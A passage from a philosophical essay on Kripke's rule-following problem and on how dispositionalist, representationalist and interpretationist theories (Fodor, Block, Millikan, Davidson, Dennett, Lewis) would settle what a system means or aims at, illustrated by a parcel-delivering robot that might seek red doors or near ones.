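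Under a simpler proposal from the same critique, someone means plus if they would give the sum for any numbers they could in principle grasp, and if addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* also replaces the requirement to give every sum with an easier one. An easier requirement is reasonable, since no human could meet Kripke's original one. But the critique's version excludes skaddition by appealing to simplicity, which is not one of the person's dispositions.

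### Is the disposition to add there but blocked?

C. B. Martin and John Heil (1998) offer a different defence. A packed glass is still fragile even though it would not break if struck. Similarly, people may be disposed to give every sum, even the ones they could never actually give, because something prevents the disposition from showing itself. Kripke seems to assume that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would respond if tested. He needs one half of this assumption to infer that a person who would not give a sum is not disposed to give it. He needs the other half to infer that a person who mistakenly answers 456 to 189 + 277, instead of 466, is disposed to answer 456. Finks and masks show that neither inference is safe.

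Handfield and Bird accept that the assumption is false but doubt that this rescues the theory. The sorcerer and the packing are outside the glass, whereas a poor memory and a short life belong to the person. If the sorcerer instead enchanted the glass itself, so that striking it would change its structure and keep it whole, it would seem more natural to say that the glass was no longer fragile. They also describe Joon, who cannot digest lactose but avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, but the enzyme masks this. Jim's body makes lactase, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant but has a permanent mask inside him.

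The philosopher Michael Fara thinks a thing can have a disposition despite an internal mask if the mask is temporary. His view would cover someone who is too drunk to add, but not people's inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in their heads, which is permanent.

If we nevertheless allow a permanent internal mask, a person might be disposed to answer a sum that takes more than two hundred years, and also disposed to die within two hundred years. But someone who forgets to carry would likewise have two dispositions, one to answer 466 and one to answer 456. A defender of the view must then explain why the first determines what the person means. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem.

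Martin and Heil could answer that the relevant disposition belongs to a part of the person. Similarly, a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't show longer sums, but one might say that its processor adds and that the display and memory merely limit it. Handfield and Bird reply that every part of a brain decays, so confining the disposition to one part does not remove all the masks. Also, without memory, the processor may only be able to add single digits, and one would still have to explain why it counts alone rather than together with its memory. They suggest a possible answer, that evolutionary history might single out some parts by their function, but this would appeal to something besides present dispositions.

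### Small steps in normal conditions

Jared Warren (2020) explains a large disposition as a combination of small ones. A person who adds on paper needs to know the sums of single digits and be able to write down a digit, carry, and move one column to the left. A sum with a million columns requires the same steps as a sum with three, repeated more times. So a person may have every disposition that the long sum requires, even if nobody could finish it. To say so, we only need to imagine the same person working on one more column, not someone with a larger brain.

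This seems to me the best reply to the finitude problem, but it depends on the steps being right, so it needs a solution to the error problem. Warren's solution is that someone means plus if they have a stable disposition to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or a mind-altering gas, interferes with the person's general cognitive functioning. A disposition is stable if the proportion of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. Warren says that none of this mentions meaning or intention.

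Critics doubt that Warren can describe "normal" situations without presupposing what the person means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the disposition he describes fits a person who means plus and answers correctly, but also a person who means some quus-like function and keeps making mistakes by giving sums. To rule out the second possibility for every such function, the description of normal situations would apparently have to include the fact that the person means plus. Warren's defenders can reply that a theory of what constitutes meaning does not have to make its rivals logically inconsistent, just as the claim that water is H₂O does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy anticipates this reply and answers that the difficulty lies in choosing the conditions. It questions why a description that does not mention meaning would pick out the conditions that make plus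 the function meant.

Smith is rested, sober and clear-headed but still forgets to carry, and answers 28. If this is a normal situation, Warren's theory gives Smith the wrong meaning, as the simple theory did. If forgetting to carry counts as interference, we need a reason to say so, and the obvious reason is that Smith is trying to add.

Boghossian has another argument against fixing the conditions by scientific discovery. Quiet and rest help humans to add, but there could be creatures who add best in a noisy room with harsh lights and no sleep. His example is Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like gangster from *Star Wars*. If meaning plus were the same as giving sums under conditions ideal for humans, Jabba could not mean plus. This counts against identifying meaning with one particular disposition, but not against supervenience, which allows meaning plus to depend on different dispositions in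 different creatures.

Henry Jackman (2024) argues that Kripke's objections apply only to theories that tie each meaning to a single disposition, and that theories based on all of a person's dispositions together can survive them. This helps explain how Smith's answer of 28 could be a mistake. Suppose Smith would count two heaps of nineteen marbles as thirty-eight, would protest if a shopkeeper gave change on the basis that 19 + 19 is 28, and would be embarrassed to see the two results side by side. Together, these dispositions look like those of someone who means plus but carries badly. If Smith would do none of this, it is less clear that 28 is a mistake. But even taken together, Smith's dispositions cover no more cases than before, so they still don't rule out skaddition.

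Boghossian concludes that if natural facts alone determine what people mean, then what they mean is indeterminate. He first treats dispositions as the only relevant natural facts, then argues that adding others would not help. A dispositionalist could accept the conclusion and say that nothing settles what "+" means for numbers that no one could grasp. This is a strange result for arithmetic, since most people think that those sums have right answers and that "+" refers to them. It would matter less for a goal such as fetching parcels, where the cases beyond anyone's reach have little practical importance.

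### The same difficulties with goals

Tugby traces a parallel history in the theory of goals. From the 1940s, with thermostats and guided missiles in mind, some philosophers and scientists tried to define goal-directedness by patterns of behaviour. A system is "plastic" towards an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and "persistent" if it makes up for disturbances along the way. A falcon is both, since it finds prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves. On this theory, a system can have a goal without natural selection or a designer's intentions. In 1950, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised so that it kills innocent people even though its designer never intended that.

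This suggests a better test of the parcel robot than a single trip. Engineers could lock the blue door and see whether the robot goes to the green door, which is the next nearest, or to the red one beyond it. They could start it from different corridors and put boxes in its way. An outcome the robot keeps reaching despite such changes is more plausibly its goal than one it reaches by only one route.

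But a system can also have a goal it never reaches, like a machine that keeps overshooting its target. So the theory has to appeal to what a system would do in other circumstances, which raises the problem of finks and masks, as the example of the cat distracted by salmon showed. The theory can also imply that a system has more goals than it does. The cat at the mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't waiting for cream.

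Tugby suggests reversing the order of explanation. After giving up on defining fragility by what would happen, many philosophers came to treat dispositions as real, irreducible powers. Similarly, a system might have a real property of being directed at an outcome, and what it would do in various circumstances would follow from that property. This would explain how a system can be directed at an outcome it never reaches, because a power is for something whether or not that thing ever happens. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that a reductive definition is impossible, and he admits that his view has trouble with goals that nothing could achieve. His view also takes being directed at an outcome as basic, and so gives up on reducing it to anything else. And the engineers can't use it to determine whether the robot has a power directed at red doors or at near ones.

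### Which new cases dispositions cover

Dispositions settle some cases outside a system's record, such as what Don would say to 68 + 57 and what Wittgenstein's pupil would write after 1000, as long as the person, as they now are, could take in the question and respond. The parcel robot is in one way an easier case than a person. Its camera has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed number of possible values, so it can receive only finitely many images. If the robot keeps no memory between images, its policy pairs every possible image with a movement, and no image is too large for it to process. The finitude problem then arises only if the robot's goal concerns things its camera could never show it, such as a red door in a building it will never enter.

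The error problem remains for every case that dispositions do cover. The robot's disposition to stop at the blue door does not by itself make stopping there correct by the robot's own goal. Its other dispositions may help. A robot that stopped at the blue door but turned back whenever it saw the colour more clearly would look like a seeker of red doors that sometimes misjudges. The toy robot, which goes to the nearest door unless its distance sensor fails and then to the red one, does not correct itself in this way. One could call it a seeker of near doors with a fallback, or a seeker of red doors that is easily distracted by nearer ones. Both descriptions fit everything it would ever do, and even a complete policy provably does not determine a system's goal unless one assumes something about how well the system pursues it.

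## The view that inner representations settle it

Two parcel robots could respond to every possible camera image with the same movement and still work differently inside. One might store something like the sentence "the parcel is at the red door" as its goal, and work out each movement from that goal and a map of the building. The other might look up each image in an enormous list that pairs images with movements. Representationalists think this internal difference matters, because only the first robot has an inner state with the content "red door" that guides what it does.

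### Thoughts with parts

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that minds store representations that have parts, much as sentences have words. The thought that tigers have stripes and the thought that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers, which is why both are about tigers.

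Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version of this view. They hold that believing something and desiring it are two different relations to the same representation. They dislike the picture, common among philosophers, of two boxes in the head, one for beliefs and one for desires, that can hold the same sentence, because it suggests that all of a person's beliefs sit in one place. In their view, a representation is a belief because of how the mind acquires, stores and changes it. Similarly, a robot's representation of a parcel at the red door would be a goal if the robot acted to make it true, and a belief if the robot relied on it as already true.

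The parts explain how behaviour extends to new cases. Suppose builders move the red door to the third floor. Once the robot has updated its map, the old goal and the new map together produce a trip the robot has never made. It needs no new instruction, because the part of the goal that stands for the red door is also part of the map.

Fodor argued that explaining human thought requires inner representations. Someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger, and people constantly have thoughts that are new to them. Both facts would be explained if people assemble thoughts from reusable parts. A list of dispositions could include both thoughts about the tiger, but it would not explain why someone who can think one can normally think the other.

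These arguments are contested, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use experiments on inference. In one, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly to notice consciously, and this made people quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. A mere association between the two numbers would presumably have worked in both directions. The result suggests that the mind automatically applies a rule to anything of the form "if P then Q", and such a rule would apply to sentences that nobody has read before.

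### A machine that looks up its answers

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, even one that includes everything a system would do in circumstances that never arise. He imagined programmers who list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is finite because the time and the vocabulary are both limited. They keep only the series that read as conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine repeats the search with all three lines.

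This machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge might type in an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it in the list. Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's brilliant games are no evidence that the player is brilliant. Block argues that the same method could in principle run a robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation, since a robot's senses need only distinguish finitely many inputs in a given time.

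Block claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking up answers that someone else thought of, does not count as intelligence. Someone might object that it is prejudiced to care how a system works inside, and Block agrees that it would be prejudiced to deny intelligence to Martians who behave as people do but process information differently.

Block's argument gives Fodor less support than it may seem to. It concerns whether a system is intelligent, not what its thoughts are about, and Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that his machine lacks. But the machine illustrates a difference in how systems handle new cases. It has a reply to a conversation only because the programmers put one in the list. For a two-hour test they would have to write a longer list, whereas someone who had learned to converse would carry on without needing new replies written for them.

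### What experiments add

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists need stored representations to explain behaviour that a dispositionalist can only describe. Their simplest example is a card-sorting task that Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported in 1956. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and more accurate than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two instructions pick out the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that someone given the negative instruction still sees a spade as a spade and then has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart", which takes time and causes errors.

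A dispositionalist can reply that the two groups have different dispositions, since one is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask where these dispositions come from. They think the only good answer appeals to the form of what each person has stored.

Another example comes from a 1959 experiment on how beliefs change. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, then asked them to tell the next participants that the task was fun. People paid $1 to lie later rated the task more highly than people paid $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while those paid $1 had lied for almost nothing. This conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task really had been fun. If this is right, beliefs are states that can conflict and cause one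 another to change. It does not follow that they have parts like sentences, so the evidence from card sorting and inference is more useful to Fodor.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions cannot cause behaviour by themselves. A glass's fragility does not break it until something strikes it, and a disposition to go to the fridge does not move anyone until some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the disposition's causal basis produces the behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that if this basis consists of representations, the dispositionalist has accepted their theory.

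I don't think this follows. Someone can accept that representations cause a believer's behaviour and still hold that having the belief consists in the dispositions. Schwitzgebel allows this combination in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject it because they think a belief is whatever plays the central part in the best scientific explanations of believing. Schwitzgebel thinks the word "belief" should serve people's interests when they ask what someone believes, and that they mostly want to know how the person is disposed to act, think and feel. Experiments can show which inner states exist, but they can't settle this disagreement about what to call a belief.

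### Schwitzgebel's dilemma

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also doubts that the inner states are as representationalists describe them, and raises three problems. One is identifying which representation causes a given action. Someone who goes to the kitchen for a beer may believe that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, and that there are at least three bottles in the fridge. It seems absurd to insist that exactly one of these beliefs, or exactly thirty-seven similar ones, made the person go.

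Another problem is to say which beliefs a person has stored. Most people who believe there are eight planets would also agree that there are fewer than 127, but they probably had not stored that thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a test. Inference takes time, so other things being equal, people should be slower to judge what they must infer than what they have stored.

The remaining problem is people who seem to partly believe something, such as a person who sincerely says that all races are equal but crosses the street to avoid people of another race. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that such a person stores conflicting beliefs separately and uses them on different occasions. They borrow an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. This reply is plausible, but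 it makes representationalism harder to test, since almost any mixture of behaviour would fit some set of separately stored beliefs.

Schwitzgebel turns these doubts into a dilemma for representationalists. If they say that a system stores "there is beer in the fridge" whenever it has all the dispositions of someone who believes it, they are really dispositionalists using misleading language. If they instead make specific claims about how the system works inside, then the more specific the claims are, the more likely they are to be wrong about the brain. In a 2016 post also called *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he wrote that if researchers ever found the structure that constitutes a belief, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism." By 2022 he was more guarded, and told a reader that such a discovery would weaken his argument but might not destroy it.

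A representationalist could take a position between the two options by claiming only that a system has some reusable part that is active whenever the system deals with red doors and that contributes to many different tasks. This claim goes beyond dispositions, since Block's list-searching machine has no such part, but it doesn't require an inner sentence for every belief. Researchers can investigate whether a given system has such a part.

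### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky's linguistics offers a representationalist answer to the error problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* points out that nearly all adults can understand sentences they have never met before. Chomsky explains this by a state of the speaker's mind, which he called competence, that contains the rules of the language. What speakers say, their performance, also depends on factors such as memory and background noise. By analogy, Smith, who answers 28 to 19 + 19, might have an inner state that contains the whole method of addition, including carrying, but also a bad memory that spoils the result. Smith would then mean plus but make mistakes. The same state could cover sums too long for anyone to finish.

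Kripke had anticipated this answer and objected that the notion of competence depends on that of following a rule, so it cannot be used to explain what following a rule is. Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that statements about a speaker's inner language are true or false in much the same way as statements about the chemical structure of benzene. A speaker may use one set of rules and not another, even if both produce the same sentences.

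Scholz, in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*, argues that this leaves Kripke's question unanswered. Chomsky describes competence in terms of rules that the speaker represents and uses, but the sceptic wants to know what makes it true that a speaker uses those rules. Chomsky also tried to avoid the issue of correctness by saying that linguists only describe speakers' rules. Scholz replies that the rules themselves determine what counts as correct. Adults may say that a child who says "sleeped" has the wrong rule, but if the child's own rule is to add "-ed", then "sleeped" is correct by that rule.

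Psychologists once tested which grammatical rules speakers use by assuming that each rule takes a fixed amount of time to apply, so that sentences whose grammar requires more steps should take longer to understand. Some early results fitted this prediction, but later experiments found no such relation. Researchers then allowed that the mind might process sentences by a procedure that does not match the grammar step by step. Scholz objects that if the match can be loose enough, almost any procedure will fit almost any grammar, and it becomes unclear what it means to say that a speaker uses one grammar rather than another.

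Competence is still a useful idea because it describes how a person could have the right rule and apply it badly. But it applies to Smith only if something makes Smith's inner state represent addition rather than addition without carrying. It is a further question whether the physical mechanism alone could do this.

### What gives an inner symbol its content

Unlike a word, an inner symbol cannot get its meaning from what its users intend. Boghossian points out that people have no idea what the symbols in their heads look like, so they cannot pick one out and intend it to stand for something. Even if they could, the intention would need content of its own, which would start a version of the regress of interpretations. Representationalists therefore need to explain how a symbol can have content that no one gave it.

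#### Causes

On the simplest causal theory, an inner symbol stands for whatever activates it. If horses activate it, it means "horse". But a cow on a dark night may activate it too. The theory then implies that the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", so a thinker who takes the cow for a horse has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem and, in a passage that Scholz quotes, said that it arose for every causal theory proposed up to then. The error problem therefore arises for inner symbols as well as for answers to sums.

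Fodor's solution was a condition he called asymmetric dependence. Cows on dark nights activate the symbol only because they are mistaken for horses, so if horses stopped activating it, cows would stop too. But if the thinker learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still activate it. The effect of cows depends on the effect of horses, and not the other way round, so the symbol means horse.

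This theory works best for things that have effects on people, such as horses and red doors. Numbers do not cause anything, so the theory needs some adjustment to apply to plus and quus. One could say that Smith's wrong answers depend on a general ability to give sums, and that this ability would survive if Smith stopped forgetting to carry. For cases beyond anyone's reach, Fodor could appeal to laws of nature. A law that horses activate the symbol applies to horses in general, including those on distant planets. A similar law about sums would have to cover numbers that no brain could take in, and it is doubtful that such a law exists.

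Critics also ask whether the dependence runs in the direction Fodor needs. Smith's right and wrong answers come from the same method, so we could just as naturally say that the right ones depend on a basic ability to add columns without carrying. We seem to need to know what Smith means before we can insist that the basic ability is addition.

#### Biological function

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, explains an inner state's content by its function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and the inner state that triggers the snap helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the state means food. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake, even if it would snap at pellets every time. A thing can repeatedly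 fail at its function without losing it, so this theory handles error better than one that relies only on dispositions.

Millikan's answer to quus uses the example of male hoverflies, which catch females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. Their ancestors' flights fit a simple rule for turning, but also fit a rule with a strange exception for angles no hoverfly has ever encountered. Millikan replies that the exception does not help explain how the ancestors caught females, so the rule hoverflies have the function of following does not include it. People did not evolve to do long addition, but Millikan holds that what they learn can get its function from the evolved mechanisms by which they learn it.

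A sceptic can answer that the rule with the exception would have produced the same flights, and so the same offspring. Millikan has to say that the simpler rule gives the better explanation, which adds a judgement about explanation to the facts about history. Fodor objected similarly that if food and small dark moving things nearly always went together in the frog's past, natural selection could not have favoured a state that meant one over a state that meant the other. Millikan's view also implies that if a perfect duplicate of a person were created by accident a moment ago, none of its thoughts would be about anything, because it would have no history. Millikan accepts this result, but many philosophers find it hard to believe.

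#### Conscious experience

Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and George Graham, hold that content comes from conscious experience. When someone sees a red door, the experience itself seems to present something red, without any interpretation. These philosophers extend the claim to thought. Hearing a sentence in a language one knows is a different experience from hearing the same sounds without understanding them, and in their view thinking of addition is likewise a different experience from thinking of quaddition. If so, a person who means plus and a person who means quus differ in a way that each can be aware of, even before they meet a sum they would answer differently.

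The view fits people's strong impression that they know what they are thinking. But Kripke's doubts about a special feeling of meaning "plus" also apply here, since philosophers dispute whether thoughts involve any experience beyond the words, images and feelings that come with them. The view also has trouble with beliefs that people hold while they are asleep or thinking of something else. Its defenders usually explain these beliefs by their connection to conscious states. If the view is right, a robot without experiences would have no goals of its own, however it worked inside.

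### Where the two camps overlap

In Fodor's theory, a symbol's content depends on what would activate it if things were different. A rival theory holds that a symbol gets its content from its role in reasoning, meaning the inferences that the thinker is prepared to draw with it. Both theories appeal to dispositions, though of a part of the system rather than the whole. Boghossian therefore treats causal theories and role theories as forms of dispositionalism about meaning, which face Kripke's problems of finitude and error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fodor among the critics of the claim that meaning is normative, so he could reject Kripke's third problem, which relies on that claim. He would still have to say which things a symbol correctly applies to.

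The overlap extends to the difference between belief and desire. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept some form of functionalism about belief, the view that a state is a belief because of the part it plays in the mind. One reader of Schwitzgebel's 2022 post argued that representationalists can only tell beliefs from desires by the parts they play, and so are dispositionalists with an extra claim about how the dispositions work. This fits Fodor, who needs dispositions both to give a symbol its content and to determine whether the thinker believes or wants what it represents. It doesn't fit Millikan, who relies on history, or those who rely on experience.

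### A state that tracks red doors

Suppose the engineers test the variable RED in the parcel robot's memory by putting up new doors. RED becomes active for red doors both near and far, and never for blue ones. An orange door in dim light also activates it, but only because the camera registers orange as red. On Fodor's theory, these results are good evidence that RED stands for redness, evidence the delivery log could not provide. Millikan's theory gives a less definite answer if the robot's training plays the part of natural selection, because every success in its history involved a door that was both red and the nearest.

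Even if RED stands for redness, the robot may not want to reach red doors, since a robot that avoided them or merely counted them could have the same state. For a red door to be its goal, the state has to help steer the robot. To test this, the engineers could switch RED on while the robot faced a blue door and see whether it went to that door. They could also lock the usual corridor and see whether the robot used its map to find another way to the red door, and whether it stopped looking once the parcel was there. A state that passed all these tests would play much the same role in the robot as a desire does in a person.

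The toy robot would not pass. Its number *r* represents redness about as clearly as anything could, and it pushes the robot towards red doors. But nearness has slightly more influence, and the robot has no map and doesn't represent the parcel as being anywhere. On Fodor's demanding view, the robot has no goal, while on a more liberal view it has two goals of slightly different strength, or a single goal that combines redness and nearness. The engineers all agree about what is inside the robot but disagree about which description of the whole robot makes the best sense of what it does.

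## The view that the best interpretation settles it

Interpretationists hold that having a goal just is being a system that the best overall interpretation describes as having it. Most people would assume instead that the engineers are arguing about a goal the robot already has, however anyone interprets it. Since interpretationists make goals depend on the best interpretation, they have to explain what an interpretation must fit and what makes one better than another. The American philosophers Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis gave different answers to both questions.

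### Starting from nothing

The view grew out of a thought experiment by W. V. Quine. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so "undetached rabbit part" fits everything the speaker says as well as "rabbit" does. Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation the right one.

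Davidson, who had been Quine's student, replaced the translator with a "radical interpreter", who wants to know what the speaker believes as well as what the words mean. The interpreter's data are the sentences the speaker accepts as true and the circumstances in which the speaker accepts them. Suppose the speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and once when a cat runs past at dusk. Either the word also covers cats at dusk, or the speaker took the cat for a rabbit. The interpreter could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but starts with neither. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, Davidson (1974) concludes that the interpreter must work out both together.

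The interpreter follows the principle of charity and takes speakers to be consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Applied crudely, the principle favours the strange meaning, "rabbit or cat at dusk", because it makes everything the speaker said true. Lewis preferred a version that also attributes to speakers the mistakes we would have made in their place, and anyone might mistake a cat for a rabbit at dusk. His version lets the interpreter attribute that mistake to the speaker, but the interpreter still needs a reason to prefer "rabbit".

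### Patterns in behaviour

Dennett takes observable behaviour as his data and judges an interpretation by how well it predicts that behaviour and how little work the prediction takes. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, whereas predicting it by tracing the light from the brick through the eye and nerves to the muscles would be hopeless. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent gives this kind of predictive power. Researchers have since built numerical measures of goal-directedness on this idea.

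This view can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responds with the example of a picture made of 900 dots. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form bars, and a printer has added random specks. One could transmit the picture by listing every dot, but if there aren't too many specks, it is shorter to say "bars ten dots wide, with the following exceptions". Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds it. Beliefs and goals are real in this sense, because descriptions that mention them leave out an enormous amount of physical detail.

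### Every physical fact about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more information. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, every particle in his body, and how he would respond in other circumstances. Lewis asks of Karl's thoughts, "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could discover them. The all-knowing interpreter is only a way to dramatise that question.

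Lewis judges interpretations by six principles drawn from common sense about people. Two matter most for goals. Under Charity, Karl should have the beliefs and desires we would think reasonable for someone with his history. Under Rationalization, these should give him good reasons for what he does, so that each of his actions has the highest expected value, by his own beliefs and desires, of those open to him. The other four mostly concern language; one, for example, is that Karl normally says what he believes. If no interpretation satisfies all six perfectly, the best is the one that balances them best.

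Lewis later added that the interpreter should look for the scheme that works best for Karl's whole kind. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state amounts to storing the number 6099241494. In one defective calculator, the same state has different effects, and nobody who studied that calculator alone would interpret the state this way. Lewis holds that the defective calculator still stores 6099241494 when it is in that state, because the best scheme for the model in general assigns that number to the state.

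This suggests an answer to the error problem. Smith, who forgets to carry, can still mean plus if Smith is in the state that counts as meaning plus in people generally. A drawback is that Smith's meaning then depends partly on other people. If nearly everyone forgot to carry, the best scheme might assign them all a function other than plus.

### Why fitting the behaviour is not enough

By the time he wrote *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis thought that an interpretation could fit everything a person would ever do and still be absurd. He gave a simplified proof there. In the proof, an interpretation consists of two functions over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. *C* assigns each world a probability, and *V* assigns it a degree of desirability. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the subject receives, the subject then does something with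 the highest expected value according to *C* and *V*.

Now take two worlds in which the parcel robot senses and does exactly the same things. In one, a parcel stays where the robot left it. In the other, the parcel vanishes as soon as the robot turns away. A sensible interpretation might give the first world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. Together they contribute

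0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

to the expected value of the delivery. Swapping the two pairs of numbers leaves the total at 9, so the robot's choices make just as much sense as before. But now it expects parcels to vanish behind its back and hopes that they will. An interpreter can make such swaps freely between any worlds that are alike in the subject's evidence and behaviour.

Charity has to rule out perverse interpretations, and Lewis thought it could do so only if some properties are objectively more natural than others. Sider (2025) explains in *Accept no substitutes* that the core of the idea is that perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones. Electric charge is a likely example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly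 natural ones. More natural properties are more "eligible" to be what a thought is about. So a charitable interpreter presumes that people believe emeralds are green, not grue, and that they want a long life. The interpreter does not presume that people want a long life only if they weren't born on a Monday, and otherwise want to live for an even number of weeks.

### Addition wins by default

Lewis begins his answer to Kripke with what he calls the naive solution. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. Nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so the person intends to add. Kripke's sceptic would reply that the meaning of "the same way" is in dispute, since someone who always quadds also does the same thing every time.

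Lewis thinks the naive solution is correct but needs support from a theory of properties, which must explain why instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. He says quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Its definition, "the sum, if both numbers are below 57, or else 5", contains the whole definition of addition plus a second case. Adding is less natural than charge, and quadding is not completely unnatural, but the difference between adding and quadding is enough to make quaddition a less eligible thing to intend.

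A person can still intend to quadd. Lewis imagines someone who explicitly decides to start quadding tomorrow, as a joke on philosophers. That decision would be hard to reconcile with an intention to add, and it could outweigh the presumption in favour of adding. Someone who means plus need not have made any comparable decision, because, as Lewis puts it, "Addition can win by default" when a person's states fit both interpretations.

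If this works, it solves the finitude problem, which dispositions alone could not solve. Skaddition agrees with addition on every sum that a person is disposed to answer, but its definition has a second case. Lewis allows that someone faced with a huge sum might give up and complain that it was too hard, but on his view a person can mean plus without being disposed to give every sum.

### Red doors and near doors

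The presumption helps less with the parcel robot. It rules out "the nearest door until 2030, and then the farthest", but "red" and "nearest" are both short, ordinary words, and neither contains a hidden exception. "Nearest" may be somewhat more natural in physical terms, since it depends only on distances, while many different kinds of surface look red. Such a small difference should not outweigh the robot's behaviour. If the robot would ignore a near blue door and search the building for a red one, then on the best interpretation it wants red doors.

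On Lewis's view, the robot's dispositions determine which of the two goals it has. An engineer who has only the delivery log can't predict what the robot will do at the blue door, because the log fits both goals and Lewis's view favors neither by default.

The toy robot, which falls back on red doors when its distance sensor fails, is a harder case because its dispositions fit several sensible interpretations. Perhaps it wants the nearest door and treats redness as a sign of nearness, reasonably, since the two always went together in training. Perhaps it wants both and cares slightly more about nearness. Charity counts against its wanting only red doors, since it would then have to ignore its clear view of a blue one. Nothing obvious decides between the other two interpretations. Choosing the simplest complete description would not be safe either, since that description provably need not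 contain the right goal.

### Can a function be natural?

Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea applies to arithmetic. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both natural functions and the natural properties that explain similarity and laws of nature. Gold things resemble each other, and physicists can investigate how. It is much less clear how 2 + 2 = 4 and 68 + 57 = 125 would resemble each other.

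Lewis's defenders can appeal to length of definition, which applies to functions as well as properties, but length depends on vocabulary. In a language with a basic word for quaddition, addition would need the extra clause. Lewis avoids this problem for properties by allowing only words for perfectly natural properties and the vocabulary of logic. A strong enough logic can define addition, and the definition of quaddition would then be longer. But this comparison relies on logical vocabulary being privileged too, which a theory of what is fundamental in physics doesn't establish.

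Another problem is Robert Williams's argument that naturalness cannot exclude certain interpretations on which people's words are about arithmetic instead of the world around them, which Drobňák (2022) discusses in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that the argument does not apply to Lewis's actual theory, because "use plus naturalness" was only a rough guide to it.

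### Knowing what one means

Kripke had already considered the proposal that people mean plus because that hypothesis is simpler than quus. He objected that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but it cannot establish what fact they are about, and the sceptic doubts that there is one. This objection works against anyone who offers simplicity as evidence, but Lewis treats naturalness as part of what it is for a thought to have content. He denies that people just happen to think mostly about natural properties, and that interpreters take a risk when they presume that people do. In his view, there is no right answer about content without that presumption.

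Kripke and Wright also object that people know "125" fits what they mean by "+" without inferring it from their past sums. They would have to infer it if they were looking for the simplest explanation of those sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to Lewis, since nobody works out what they mean from a theory of natural properties. But what makes something true can differ from how people know it. For example, people could recognise water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

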